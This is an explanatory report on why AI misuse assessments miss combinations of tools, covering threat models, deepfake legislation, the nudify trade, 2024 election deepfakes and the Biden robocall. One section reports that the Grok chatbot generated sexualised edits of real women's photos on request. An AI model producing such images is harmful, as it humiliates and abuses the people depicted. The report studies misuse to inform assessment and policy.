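# Why AI misuse assessments focus on one technique and miss combinations of tools

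## What a threat model is, and how one can miss combinations of tools

AI misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example to defraud someone, break into a computer network, make sexual images of a real person or help build a weapon. Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, try to estimate this danger before they release a model, and governments increasingly expect them to. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the commitments developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul all call for risk assessments but leave the method largely undefined.

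The major AI developers use similar methods. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the dangers they commonly plan for: their models could help someone build biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or automate AI research. For each danger, the developer picks a capability, tests the model for it, and adds safeguards if the result reaches a set level, called a "capability threshold". These thresholds are the first shared feature listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

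That procedure suits a harm that depends on one rare capability. But in many documented harms, someone uses several tools in sequence, most of them ordinary, and an assessment that focuses on one well-known kind of model can miss the other tools.

### The terms

A *threat model* is an explicit description of who might cause a harm, what steps they would take, what means they would use, and where someone could stop them. For example, a household's threat model might be that an opportunistic thief could climb through an unlocked back window during the day, and that a window lock would stop him.

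Computer-security engineers have long worked this way. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) presents a threat model as a diagram, with the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it below. Some branches are alternatives. A thief can pick the lock of a safe, cut the safe open, or learn the combination. Other branches must all succeed together. To get the combination by eavesdropping, for example, the thief has to listen in on the safe's owner and also get the owner to say it aloud. The tree is of little use until the analyst specifies who the attacker is, since organised criminals will pay for routes that a bored student would never try. In AI, by contrast, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

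A *headline technique* is the one model class or capability that public discussion and formal assessments treat as the source of a threat. For example, films treat lock-picking as the headline technique of burglary, but a burglar may just use an unlocked door.

A *composite pipeline* is a sequence of tools, services and human work that together produce a harm none of them produces alone. Each item in the sequence is a *component*. For example, a holiday photo posted online, a neighbour's ladder, a van and a willing buyer can together make a burglary possible, though each would not normally be considered a burglar's tool.

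The *limiting step* is the step whose difficulty most reduces the whole pipeline's chance of success. For a thief who already has the ladder and the van, it may be finding a buyer for the stolen painting. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), calls such a step a bottleneck. To find bottlenecks, they studied detailed records of past intrusions and asked experts to estimate how demanding each phase of historical cases was relative to the others, based on factors including time, effort, knowledge and how easily an attacker can repeat the step. They acknowledge that quantifying these demands is subjective.

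*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with a stated alternative, such as the internet alone. For example, if home cooks manage a soufflé six times in ten with a video lesson and four times in ten with a cookbook, the lesson gives an uplift of two in ten over the cookbook. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the word is used in several ways, some about human performance in general and some only about danger, and recommends that researchers name the system, outcome, population and comparison each time. Trials often compare people who have AI tools with people who have basic internet access, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that it is becoming hard to keep AI out of the second group, because search engines now include it and participants can open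 a chatbot at home.

*Marginal risk* is the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied the idea to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If a model repeats biology that is already on Wikipedia, it duplicates an existing risk, and if it writes scam emails, existing filters may catch them regardless of who or what wrote them. Under their framework, an assessor identifies the threat, then examines the existing risk and defences, and only then estimates what the model adds. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked gave an incomplete analysis. Those studies could still be right, but they leave the added risk unproven. Kapoor and colleagues did judge the marginal risk considerable for digitally altered sexual images.

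*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison on release day is not enough, because users may later train the model further and weaken its safeguards.

A *capability evaluation* tests what an AI system, or a person using it, can do. These tests range from quizzes and hacking puzzles to simulations of whole networks. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three questions about a given misuse: whether a system can be used for it (plausibility), how well the system works for it (performance), and whether anyone uses the system that way (actual use). Capability evaluations help assess plausibility and performance, but assessing actual use requires looking at incidents.

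### Two different errors

An assessment can leave out the ordinary components of an attack. Schneier's example was PGP, an email encryption program. In 1999, its users worried about whether their encryption keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long, while an attacker could far more easily record the victim's keystrokes or tamper with the program on the victim's disk. Lengthening the key, he wrote, was like planting one enormous stake and hoping the enemy would run into it. Rodriguez and colleagues found a similar imbalance in AI testing 25 years later. Evaluations gave much attention to exploiting software flaws and little to scouting a target, avoiding detection or keeping access once inside, although models showed significant potential in all of these.

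An assessment can also test components singly when the harm arises only from their combination. Some bank deposit boxes need two keys, and an inspector who tried each key alone would report that neither opens the box. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, make this complaint about current practice, in which a benchmark score for one capability triggers a set of safeguards and nobody looks at how capabilities interact. Goldstein and Sastry give a concrete reason to worry: a model that fails a task on its own may succeed once testers connect it to specialised tools or let it try again. (Whether an evaluation should cover the bare model or the system around it is a debate of its own.)

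The two errors need different fixes. If a team lists every component but tests each one separately, a longer list will not help. Another team might run a realistic test of the whole pipeline but leave out the human work that real criminals rely on, and making the rest of the test more realistic will not make up for that omission.

### The arithmetic of a chain

If every step must succeed, the chance that the whole pipeline succeeds is the product of the success rates of the steps:

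P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for multi-stage cyberattacks. An example with four unlabelled steps is enough to show how it works.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole chain | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.036 | |
| Perfect tool at step two | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.072 | ×2 |
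| Ordinary tool at step three | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.18 | ×5 |
| Both tools | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 | ×10 |

The whole chain starts out less reliable than its weakest step. Raising one step's success rate from p to q multiplies the chain's success rate by q/p. Step two already works half the time, so even a flawless tool there only doubles the total. Step three works one time in ten, so a tool that raises it to one in two multiplies the total by five, and a flawless tool would multiply it by ten.

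Suppose an evaluator tests the two tools separately, each on its own step. The perfect tool raises success by 50 percentage points and the ordinary one by 40, so the evaluator ranks the perfect tool first. But the ordinary tool would raise the current chain's overall chance of success more.

How much each tool helps also depends on the other. Alone, the perfect tool adds 3.6 percentage points to the chance of overall success, but it adds 18 once the ordinary tool is in place. An assessor who relied on a measurement made before step three became easier would underestimate the perfect tool's effect by a factor of five, even though the measurement was accurate when it was made.

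### What the formula leaves out

Because steps depend on each other, multiplying their probabilities gives an exact result only if each one is the chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. Testing each step separately does not measure that. Murray and colleagues note that an intruder who has found a way to move between machines may reuse it later in the same attack, which makes the later move easier. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of which events depend on which, can represent such links. Jackson and colleagues caution that these networks need many estimates, and that experts have trouble giving well-calibrated ones.

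Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimates for the separate phases of an intrusion and got an overall success probability of 0.084. They also had a direct test of the same quantity, in which a frontier model completed an entire simulated intrusion in six of ten trials, or 0.60. That is about seven times the product, and they leave the discrepancy as an open question. Dependence between steps may not explain all of it. They had adapted the phase estimates from a model of ransomware against small firms, whereas the simulation had a different objective, and success in a simulation does not directly measure success in real crime. Still, anyone who had only the product would have thought the model much less likely to succeed.

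Attackers also have alternative ways to complete a step. Suppose step three, which has a 0.1 chance of success, has an alternative with a 0.4 chance. If an attacker can try both and their chances are independent, the step succeeds with probability 1 − (0.9 × 0.6) = 0.46, and the whole chain's probability of success rises to about 0.17 without any new tool. If there is time for only one, the attacker takes the better one, and the chain's probability is 0.144.

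An attacker can also try repeatedly. Even a pipeline that works only 3.6% of the time has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent tries. This matters a good deal for fraud, where the criminal may lose almost nothing from a failed attempt.

The formula has no term for the size of the harm either. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, then compare the result with the same calculation for a world without AI. In their worked illustration, public access to a model at the capability level they studied adds about $68 billion a year in cybercrime damage. Nearly $50 billion of that comes from high-volume crime such as phishing and email fraud, and most of the rest comes from skilled intrusions into large firms. They chose the inputs and say that the dominance of high-volume crime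 is a modelling choice, so the split isn't evidence about the world, but it does show how an unremarkable pipeline with many users can cause more total harm than an impressive one with few.

No formula can include a step that nobody wrote down. Jackson and colleagues trace this style of analysis to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety and point out that it suits machines whose failure modes engineers can list in advance. Engineers can't list in advance all the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail.

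### Frontier models as components

Frontier models can still be dangerous. A frontier model can be one component of an attack, and it can also operate the other components if it has an agent framework, which is software that lets a language model plan, call other programs and act on the results. The simulated intrusion that Anterola and colleagues rely on has 32 steps. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, finished it six times in ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, finished it twice in ten, and none of the earlier models they list finished it once. In the four-step example, a model that raised the chance of success at every step to 0.9 would raise the chance for the whole chain from 0.036 to 0.66, an eighteenfold gain that no single-step tool could match. The importance of a well-known capability therefore has to be assessed case by case.

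### Four questions for any case

1. What did the assessment name? A law, a forecast or a company's safety policy usually states which technology it is about, so this is a matter of reading.
2. What did the harm use? Incident records and investigations can answer, with the reservation, which Goldstein and Sastry raise, that people who misuse AI try to hide it and the visible cases may not be typical.
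3. Which step was limiting? Records seldom state this outright, and analysts may have to infer it from costs, delays and failures.
4. Where did an intervention work? If blocking one component ended the harm, attackers had no good substitute for it. If they carried on by other means, they did.

Schneier's safe shows why the answer to the fourth question can be disappointing. The cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment was to bribe the person who knew the combination, which cost $20,000. Suppose the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe now costs $80,000. The cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the thief can hire thugs to make threats instead.

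## Deepfake law and sexual images: the statute that named one kind of model

A deepfake is a picture, video or recording made or altered with machine learning so that it seems to show a real person doing or saying something they never did. The word comes from the username of a Reddit member who, in late 2017, began posting pornographic videos with actresses' faces placed on other women's bodies. In 2020 the US Congress passed one of the first federal laws on deepfakes, the *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act*, or IOGAN Act. Its title names only one kind of model. The Reddit member probably used a different kind, and current services for faking sexual images typically use a third.

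### Three ways to make a fake face

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into pictures. The discriminator receives both real photographs and generated pictures and estimates how likely each is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them, so the pictures improve over many rounds. If the generator became perfect, the discriminator could only guess. Researchers introduced the method in 2014, and within five years GANs were producing convincing portraits of people who did not exist. That may be why the name became attached to deepfakes in general.

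An *autoencoder* has two parts, which are trained together rather than against each other. The encoder compresses a picture into a short numerical summary, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that summary. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. A face-swapping program uses one encoder and two decoders. The encoder is trained on photographs of both people, while each decoder is trained to rebuild only one of them. Because the encoder is shared, its summaries tend to capture what the faces can have in common, such as the direction of the head, the expression and the lighting. To swap the faces, the program summarises a frame of one person and sends the summary to the other person's decoder, which produces the second face with the first one's expression. In 2017 this required many photographs of both people, a good graphics card and some time.

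A *diffusion model* is a neural network trained to estimate the random speckle that software has added to pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure speckle and removes a little at a time, usually guided by a written description. It can also alter an existing photograph. *Leveraging Arbitrary Data Sources for AI-Generated Image Detection Without Sacrificing Generalization* (2026) describes diffusion as the dominant way to generate images.

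The face-swapping code that circulated under the Reddit member's name was an autoencoder without a discriminator. This is good evidence of how the member made the 2017 videos, though it does not prove how each one was made. The three families of model also overlap, so a law that depended on telling them apart would be awkward to apply. Programmers soon added discriminators to sharpen swapped faces, and Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-weight diffusion model, works on pictures that an autoencoder has first compressed.

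### What Congress wrote

Section 6 of the IOGAN Act defines a GAN as a process in which a generator and a discriminator "compete against each other to become more accurate". This is a fair description of a GAN, and it excludes ordinary autoencoders and diffusion models.

The Act's wording is looser elsewhere. Its long title, which states the law's purpose, refers to the outputs of GANs, "otherwise known as deepfakes", as if the two were the same. It also mentions "other comparable techniques that may be developed in the future", wording already in the version that the House of Representatives passed in 2019. In finding 5, Congress acknowledged that GANs would probably not be the only way to make a credible deepfake. The drafters expected alternatives to come later, but face-swapping autoencoders had already been around for three years when the Act became law, and researchers had published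 an influential diffusion model in June 2020.

The parts of the Act that assign work to agencies are broader still. Section 3 requires the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, to support work on "manipulated or synthesized content", with GANs as one example, so a scientist who wanted to study autoencoders could have applied for funding. Sections 4 and 5 cover technical standards and a report on cooperation with industry. These two sections mention GANs five times, and the words "or other technologies" follow every mention except one, in a clause about consulting outsiders on research needs.

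An early summary of the bill by the House Science Committee mentions only GANs, but defines them as software trained on authentic inputs, such as photographs, to generate similar artificial ones. Autoencoders and diffusion models also fit that definition. The committee seems to have used "GAN" as a general term for this kind of software, which may be how the name got into the bill.

Congress therefore focused on GANs in the Act's name and definition, but hardly at all in its instructions to the agencies. The name also did little harm because the Act prohibits nothing, so there was no penalty to escape by switching to a different model.

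The Act's larger gap was that its text never mentions sexual images. Congress justified it by the "grave national security and societal impact potential" of GANs. Yet in 2019 Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection, had counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96% of them as pornographic. The count covered only videos the company could find, and dedicated pornography sites are easier to find than a fake sent privately to an employer. Even so, the figure is high enough that sexual images were probably not a side issue.

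The mismatch matters because the Act's main remedies (detection tools, watermarks and public education) help people tell real from fake. That is useful against a forged speech, but a woman whose colleagues pass around a fake nude of her may be humiliated even if they all know it is fake.

### Detectors and unfamiliar generators

The choice of model family mattered more in laboratories than in the statute. A deepfake detector is usually a neural network that learns the traces a generator leaves. GANs, for instance, tend to leave regular patterns when they enlarge a picture. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, notes that diffusion models leave visibly different traces. A detector that has learned only one set of traces can miss the other.

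*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of deepfake detectors on real-world material. It ran freely available detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, mostly from social media, that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024. It scored the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item, so guessing gives 0.5. Three image detectors that had scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on older test sets fell to between 0.52 and 0.56. Average AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images.

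Only part of that fall comes from new kinds of generator. Two of the video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on clips that appeared to come from diffusion models, and retraining on some of the new material cut the gap to 5.4%. But when a forger had changed something other than a face, such as an object or a body, the gap grew from 17.4% to 35.5% after retraining. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to the design of most video detectors, which are built on the assumption that any forgery will be in the face. The users had also flagged these items because they were hard to judge, so the collection is harder than typical social media content. The best commercial products reached 78% accuracy on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio, compared with an estimated 90% or more for trained human analysts.

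Detectors improved during the next year and a half, but they still worked best on familiar kinds of images. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) examined a detector that averaged 90.0% accuracy on diffusion images but only 72.5% on images from GANs, the older technique. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) found that several detectors trained on diffusion images also failed on GAN images. *CoDA* (2026) reports that several older detectors still got markedly worse when they moved from GAN images to diffusion images.

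Both weaknesses look fixable. The method in *Reduce the Artifacts Bias* brought the two averages to 92.2% and 89.8%, and CoDA's detector reached 98.2% on a GAN benchmark and 95.9% on one that includes recent diffusion models. These results warrant some caution because each detector's tests were chosen in the same paper that introduced it.

Even with the two families balanced, a detector can fail on a much smaller change. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a detector trained on figures from Google's Nano Banana image generator correctly identified 97.57% of them but only 28.40% of figures from an OpenAI generator. These were scientific diagrams, so the results may not apply to faces. In *EIB-Net* (2026), several older networks trained on pictures of bedrooms scored above 90% on similar pictures but between 57% and 81% on a test with different scenes.

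If the standards agency had taken the IOGAN Act's title literally and measured detectors only on GAN images, it could have endorsed tools that would soon stop working. The phrase "or other technologies" allowed it to test more broadly. But the bedroom result suggests that even a complete list of model families would have been the wrong goal. Detectors need to be tested on material their developers have not seen, regardless of what technology produced it.

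### The "nudify" trade

"Nudify" services take a photograph of a clothed person and return a fake nude. Some also swap faces into pornography, and since 2025 more have offered short explicit videos made from one photograph, according to *AI nudifiers pivot to video* in Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. These services are the clearest case of a combination of tools in synthetic media, because the image model is only one of several things a customer needs.

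*Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies online abuse and extremism, found 181 websites where users could upload a real person's picture and get a sexualised one back. Together, the sites averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026. That total is not a count of abusers, because someone who visited three sites may be counted three times and some of the sites are general photo editors with weak safeguards. A Save the Children survey in Spain, which Lakatos cites in the 2025 Indicator investigation *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, gives a better sense of the number of victims. One in five of the young people who responded said they had been the target of a deepfake nude while still a minor.

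Lakatos and a colleague reviewed 85 nudify sites by hand and inspected their source code to see which other companies' services they used. Later that year, Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) followed up on ten of the most popular sites. These investigations and the Institute's work show what the ordinary components did.

| Component | Role in the trade | What investigators found |
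|---|---|---|
| Hosting and delivery | Keeps the site online | Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of 85 sites (Lakatos) |
| Sign-in | Lets a customer open an account quickly | Google's sign-in appeared on 53 of 85 sites (Lakatos) |
| Payment | Collects the money | Traces of Square on 39 of 181 sites, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20 (Institute for Strategic Dialogue) |
| Advertising | Finds customers | More than 25,000 ads on Meta's platforms in 2025 (Indicator) |
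| Search engines | Lead people to the site | A quarter of visits to the ten largest sites (Institute for Strategic Dialogue) |
| Social media | Leads people to the site | 3.6% of visits to those ten, over half of them from YouTube and X (Institute for Strategic Dialogue) |

None of these services is unusual or designed for abuse. The Institute found no evidence that the mainstream payment companies knew what their services were supporting, and it did not check whether every payment logo on a site worked. Its researchers looked closely at 28 sites and found card payments that passed through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for card companies to notice the merchant. One large site recruited people to handle its payments, and a test of an image model would not reveal any of these arrangements.

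The image model usually costs the operators little. According to the Institute, most nudify tools run on general-purpose image models that anyone can download, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, and some services charge as little as a dollar a picture. The target's photograph is often already public. Operators put visible effort into advertising, sales commissions and complicated payment arrangements, so the main constraint on these businesses now seems to be finding customers and getting paid. This is an inference, since no operator has published accounts.

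For an ordinary abuser in 2017, the limiting step was probably making the image at all. Capable image models, offered through a simple website, removed that obstacle and were an important part of the problem. Kapoor and colleagues had good reason to judge the marginal risk considerable here. But once a step works nearly every time, improving it further adds little to the number of people who can complete the whole process. Better models can still make each result worse for the victim, as the move to video has done.

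Pressure on the supporting companies has had mixed results. In March 2026 the Institute easily found nudify apps in both Apple's and Google's app stores, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. Yet the ten popular websites in Indicator's follow-up received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, despite two years of lawsuits, moderation and new legislation. Operators who lose one host or payment service can often find another.

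### The Grok episode

In the winter of 2025–26, people could skip most of that pipeline. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, could edit pictures on request inside the social network X. Users began replying to photographs women had posted of themselves, asking Grok to undress or degrade the women.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched X for requests to change a woman's clothing or appearance and found more than 428,000 posted between November 2025 and 1 April 2026. Most were posted between the end of December and 11 January. The Institute did not establish how many of the requests produced an image. Some of the sexualised pictures from December were still on X in late March.

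Here one corporate group supplied the image model, the user accounts, the site that held the victims' photographs and the audience, so no separate website had to advertise for customers. An evaluator who tested the image model alone could have discovered that it would produce sexualised edits of real people, which would have been useful to know. But the evaluator would have missed that an edit could appear publicly in the replies to a woman's own post, where her friends and followers would see it. The Institute found that public humiliation was a common motive for this kind of abuse, so the public setting was a large part of the harm.

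Concentration also made the abuse easier to stop. X limited image editing to paying users on 9 January 2026, and Grok received further safeguards against undressing edits on 14 January. The Institute's researchers concluded that Grok then appeared to stop producing the images. Users kept requesting them, in about 33,000 posts in February and 15,000 in March. The safeguards may explain the drop, but press attention also faded over the same weeks. A search of X also can't show how many users took the same photographs to a nudify site instead.

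Interventions work at a different point here than they do for the 181 websites. A safeguard on the model helped a lot where one company ran both the model and everything around it, but it helps much less where an operator can download a model and remove its safeguards.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress legislated on deepfakes again in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), this time without naming a type of model. The Act defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate image of an identifiable person, made with "software, machine learning, artificial intelligence, or any other computer-generated or technological means", that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. Because this definition depends on the resulting image, it covers forgeries made with a GAN, an autoencoder, a diffusion model or manual editing in a photo editor.

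This breadth has already been useful. In June 2026 the Justice Department (2026) seized two domains that hosted fake sexual images of famous women. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that prosecutors called it the first domain seizure under the Act, and that the site described its contents as digitally retouched and altered photographs. Under a law restricted to GANs, prosecutors would have had to work out how somebody had made each picture. French investigators, who arrested a suspected administrator, counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people.

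The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish a digital forgery of an adult without consent if the image is not a matter of public concern and publishing it is meant to cause harm or does cause it. The maximum sentence is two years. If the victim is a minor, the maximum is three years, and the crime requires an intent to abuse or humiliate the minor or to gratify sexual desire. Threatening to publish is also a crime. The Act also requires online platforms to set up a way for victims to request removal. Within 48 hours of a valid request, a platform must take the image down and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

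Both parts are about publication, so someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate and keeps it on a phone has not committed the publication offence. The requirement that the image look authentic could exclude crude fakes that are still degrading. The definition of an intimate image also depends on nudity or sexually explicit conduct, so it may not cover many of the edits people requested from Grok. Masnick, writing on the technology blog Techdirt in July 2026, describes those edits as putting people, including children, in bathing suits.

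Critics worry more that the removal duty covers too much. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that such images are a serious and gendered harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The incentives give that objection some force. A platform risks a penalty if it misses the 48-hour deadline but is protected from liability if it removes a lawful picture in good faith, so deleting is the safe choice. Naming a technique would not help, because the problem is how a platform can verify a complaint.

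The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints. It had already reminded fifteen large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their obligations. It then warned twelve nudify companies by letter that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The template for those letters concerns the companies' failure to offer victims a way to request removal. The FTC did not accuse them of breaking the law by generating the images, which the removal duty does not address, and it said the letters were not a formal finding. On 23 September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs people to the complaints site if a platform has ignored them for 48 hours.

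Criminal cases have moved faster. The first conviction, announced in April 2026, was of an Ohio man who pleaded guilty after a long harassment campaign against women and minors. In May, the Justice Department announced the arrest of two more people, accused of scheming to create and distribute AI pornography. By July there had been three successful prosecutions, all against people with several victims, according to Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the court-reporting site Court Watch. Court Watch doubted that the law would be as effective against a lone ex-boyfriend or classmate.

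The Ohio case also shows how little one model can matter to a determined abuser. Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole* reports that, according to prosecutors, the man had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and had used over 100 web-based models. Prosecutors did not need to show which model had made which picture. If one developer had tested its own model and blocked this use, it would have removed only one of his hundred or so options.

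Minnesota has targeted the tools directly with a law against "nudification" technology, which xAI has sued to block. Masnick, who has no sympathy for the apps or for xAI, thinks the law is probably unconstitutional because it is so broad. Such a ban has to describe the forbidden software without also covering ordinary photo editors, which is a harder version of the drafting problem Congress had in 2020.

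## The 2024 elections: forecasts of deepfakes and what was counted

More than 60 countries, home to over half the world's population, held elections in 2024. Generative AI (models that produce text, pictures, audio or video) had been in wide public use for little more than a year, and many officials expected it to flood the campaigns with convincing lies. In its October review, *AI-pocalypse Now?*, the Munich Security Conference (2024) noted that Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, had compared AI disinformation to an "atomic bomb".

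The World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting, made one of the most quoted forecasts. In January 2024 it ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. That ranking covered all falsehoods, whatever tools people used to make them. "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" came second in a separate ranking of the risks most likely to cause a global crisis during 2024. News coverage conflated the two, presenting the forecast about falsehoods in general as a forecast about AI. An Associated Press story by Chan (2024) carried the headline *AI-powered misinformation is the world's biggest short-term threat, Davos report says*.

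People could also mislead voters with older methods. Paris and Donovan, in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019), coined the term *cheap fake* for misleading media made by simple editing, staging or false captions, without machine learning. In 2024 someone slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for US president, so that she seemed to slur her words. Someone else cut the word "not" from a clip of Rahul Gandhi, an Indian opposition leader, so that he seemed to predict victory for his opponent, Narendra Modi. In another video, a woman falsely claimed that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run crash. The video was staged, and analysts traced it to a Russian network, according to a review of the year by the fact-checkers at PolitiFact, published by Poynter (2024).

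### Seventy-eight uses of AI

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) compared the forecasts with every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. WIRED included only material already in circulation, and only when it or another outlet was highly certain that someone had used generative AI (*AI Election Project Methodology and Submission Information*).

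Kapoor and Narayanan sorted the cases by intent. They classed faked recordings of candidates, for example, as deceptive. They counted satire, openly declared uses and chatbot errors as non-deceptive. By this test, 39 of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. Campaigning was the largest non-deceptive group. In 19 of 22 campaign cases, the aim seemed to be to improve campaign material, for example by translating a speech into a language the candidate did not speak. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from government reprisals.

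For each of the 39 deceptive cases, the two researchers then estimated what it would have cost to make similar content without AI, by hiring a photo editor, video editor or voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to use a hired stage actor and no AI.

This marginal-risk analysis is persuasive for single fakes. Four of the 39 were financial scams using politicians' faces, which Kapoor and Narayanan regard as a separate problem, but removing them barely changes the result. A larger weakness is that intent and cost were both matters of judgement, and the two researchers had publicly predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse. The cost argument also weakens with volume. If a fake costs $300 to make by hand and $1 with AI, the saving hardly matters to someone who needs one, but someone who wants a thousand versions across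 ten languages would spend $1,000 instead of $300,000.

### Three other counts

Kapoor and Narayanan also reported that cheap fakes had outnumbered AI content by seven to one in the American election. That ratio comes from the News Literacy Project, a nonprofit that teaches people to judge news. Shortly before election day, it reported in *Experts* (2024) that about 44% of the more than 800 falsehoods it had catalogued used a genuine picture, quotation or recording out of context, while about 6% involved AI.

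The project's final review, *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*, covered 941 falsehoods and again put the AI share at 6%. The most common single tactic, with 147 examples, was what the project calls "sheer assertion", which means making a claim without offering any evidence, real or fake. The seven-to-one ratio therefore leaves out the tactic that takes the least effort.

The share of examples involving AI also did not rise as the vote approached. An earlier post, *Track the trends*, found AI in 45 of 672 examples. If 6% of the final 941 involved AI, that is about 56, so only around a dozen of the 269 examples added later did.

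*What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024) reports that on the platforms of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up "less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation" during major elections, including those in the United States, India, Indonesia, Brazil and the European Union. As worded, this compares political AI content with fact-checked misinformation on every subject, so AI's share of political misinformation alone could be higher. Meta gave no underlying totals, and Clegg, then its president of global affairs, had an obvious interest in a reassuring result. He also noted that suspected Russian operators had posted fictitious election videos on X and Telegram instead of Meta's apps, so Meta's low figure may not hold for other platforms.

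The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a research organisation based in Switzerland, made a broader count. Its technical paper *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) found 215 incidents of generative AI use across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections, with at least one in 80% of them. Nearly half of the incidents had no known source. Candidates and parties produced a quarter, and foreign actors produced a fifth.

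The panel classified 69% of these incidents as harmful, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan found an even split, but the two studies measured different things. Kapoor and Narayanan judged the maker's intent, while the panel recorded how news reports portrayed the incident's role in the election. The panel's database draws on media coverage and includes all reported political uses of generative AI, according to its press release (2025). CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* nevertheless describes all 215 incidents as deepfake disinformation, even though it also reports that 38% of those involving national parties and candidates were beneficial.

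### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, Democratic voters began receiving automated calls in a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's. The message urged them to stay at home and save their votes for November. It became the year's best-known election deepfake, and it required several components.

| Component | Its part in the scheme | What followed |
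|---|---|---|
| Consultant | Steve Kramer, a political consultant, planned and paid for the calls | A $6 million federal fine, and acquittal at a state criminal trial |
| Cloned voice | A New Orleans street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1 | A federal ruling that robocall law covers AI voices |
| Caller identification | Phones displayed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party | The legal basis for Kramer's fine |
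| Phone carrier | Lingo Telecom vouched for the number and carried the calls | A $1 million settlement and stricter checks on customers |
| Recipients | Up to 25,000 voters heard or could have heard the message | No known effect on the result |

The cloned voice got most of the attention and was the easiest part to replace. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a human impersonator could have made the recording about as easily, because every recipient heard the same one. Getting it to thousands of phones under a trusted local number required a calling company and a carrier. The scheme also depended on voters believing that the president was calling to ask them not to vote. Biden was not on the ballot, but he won the primary comfortably on write-in votes.

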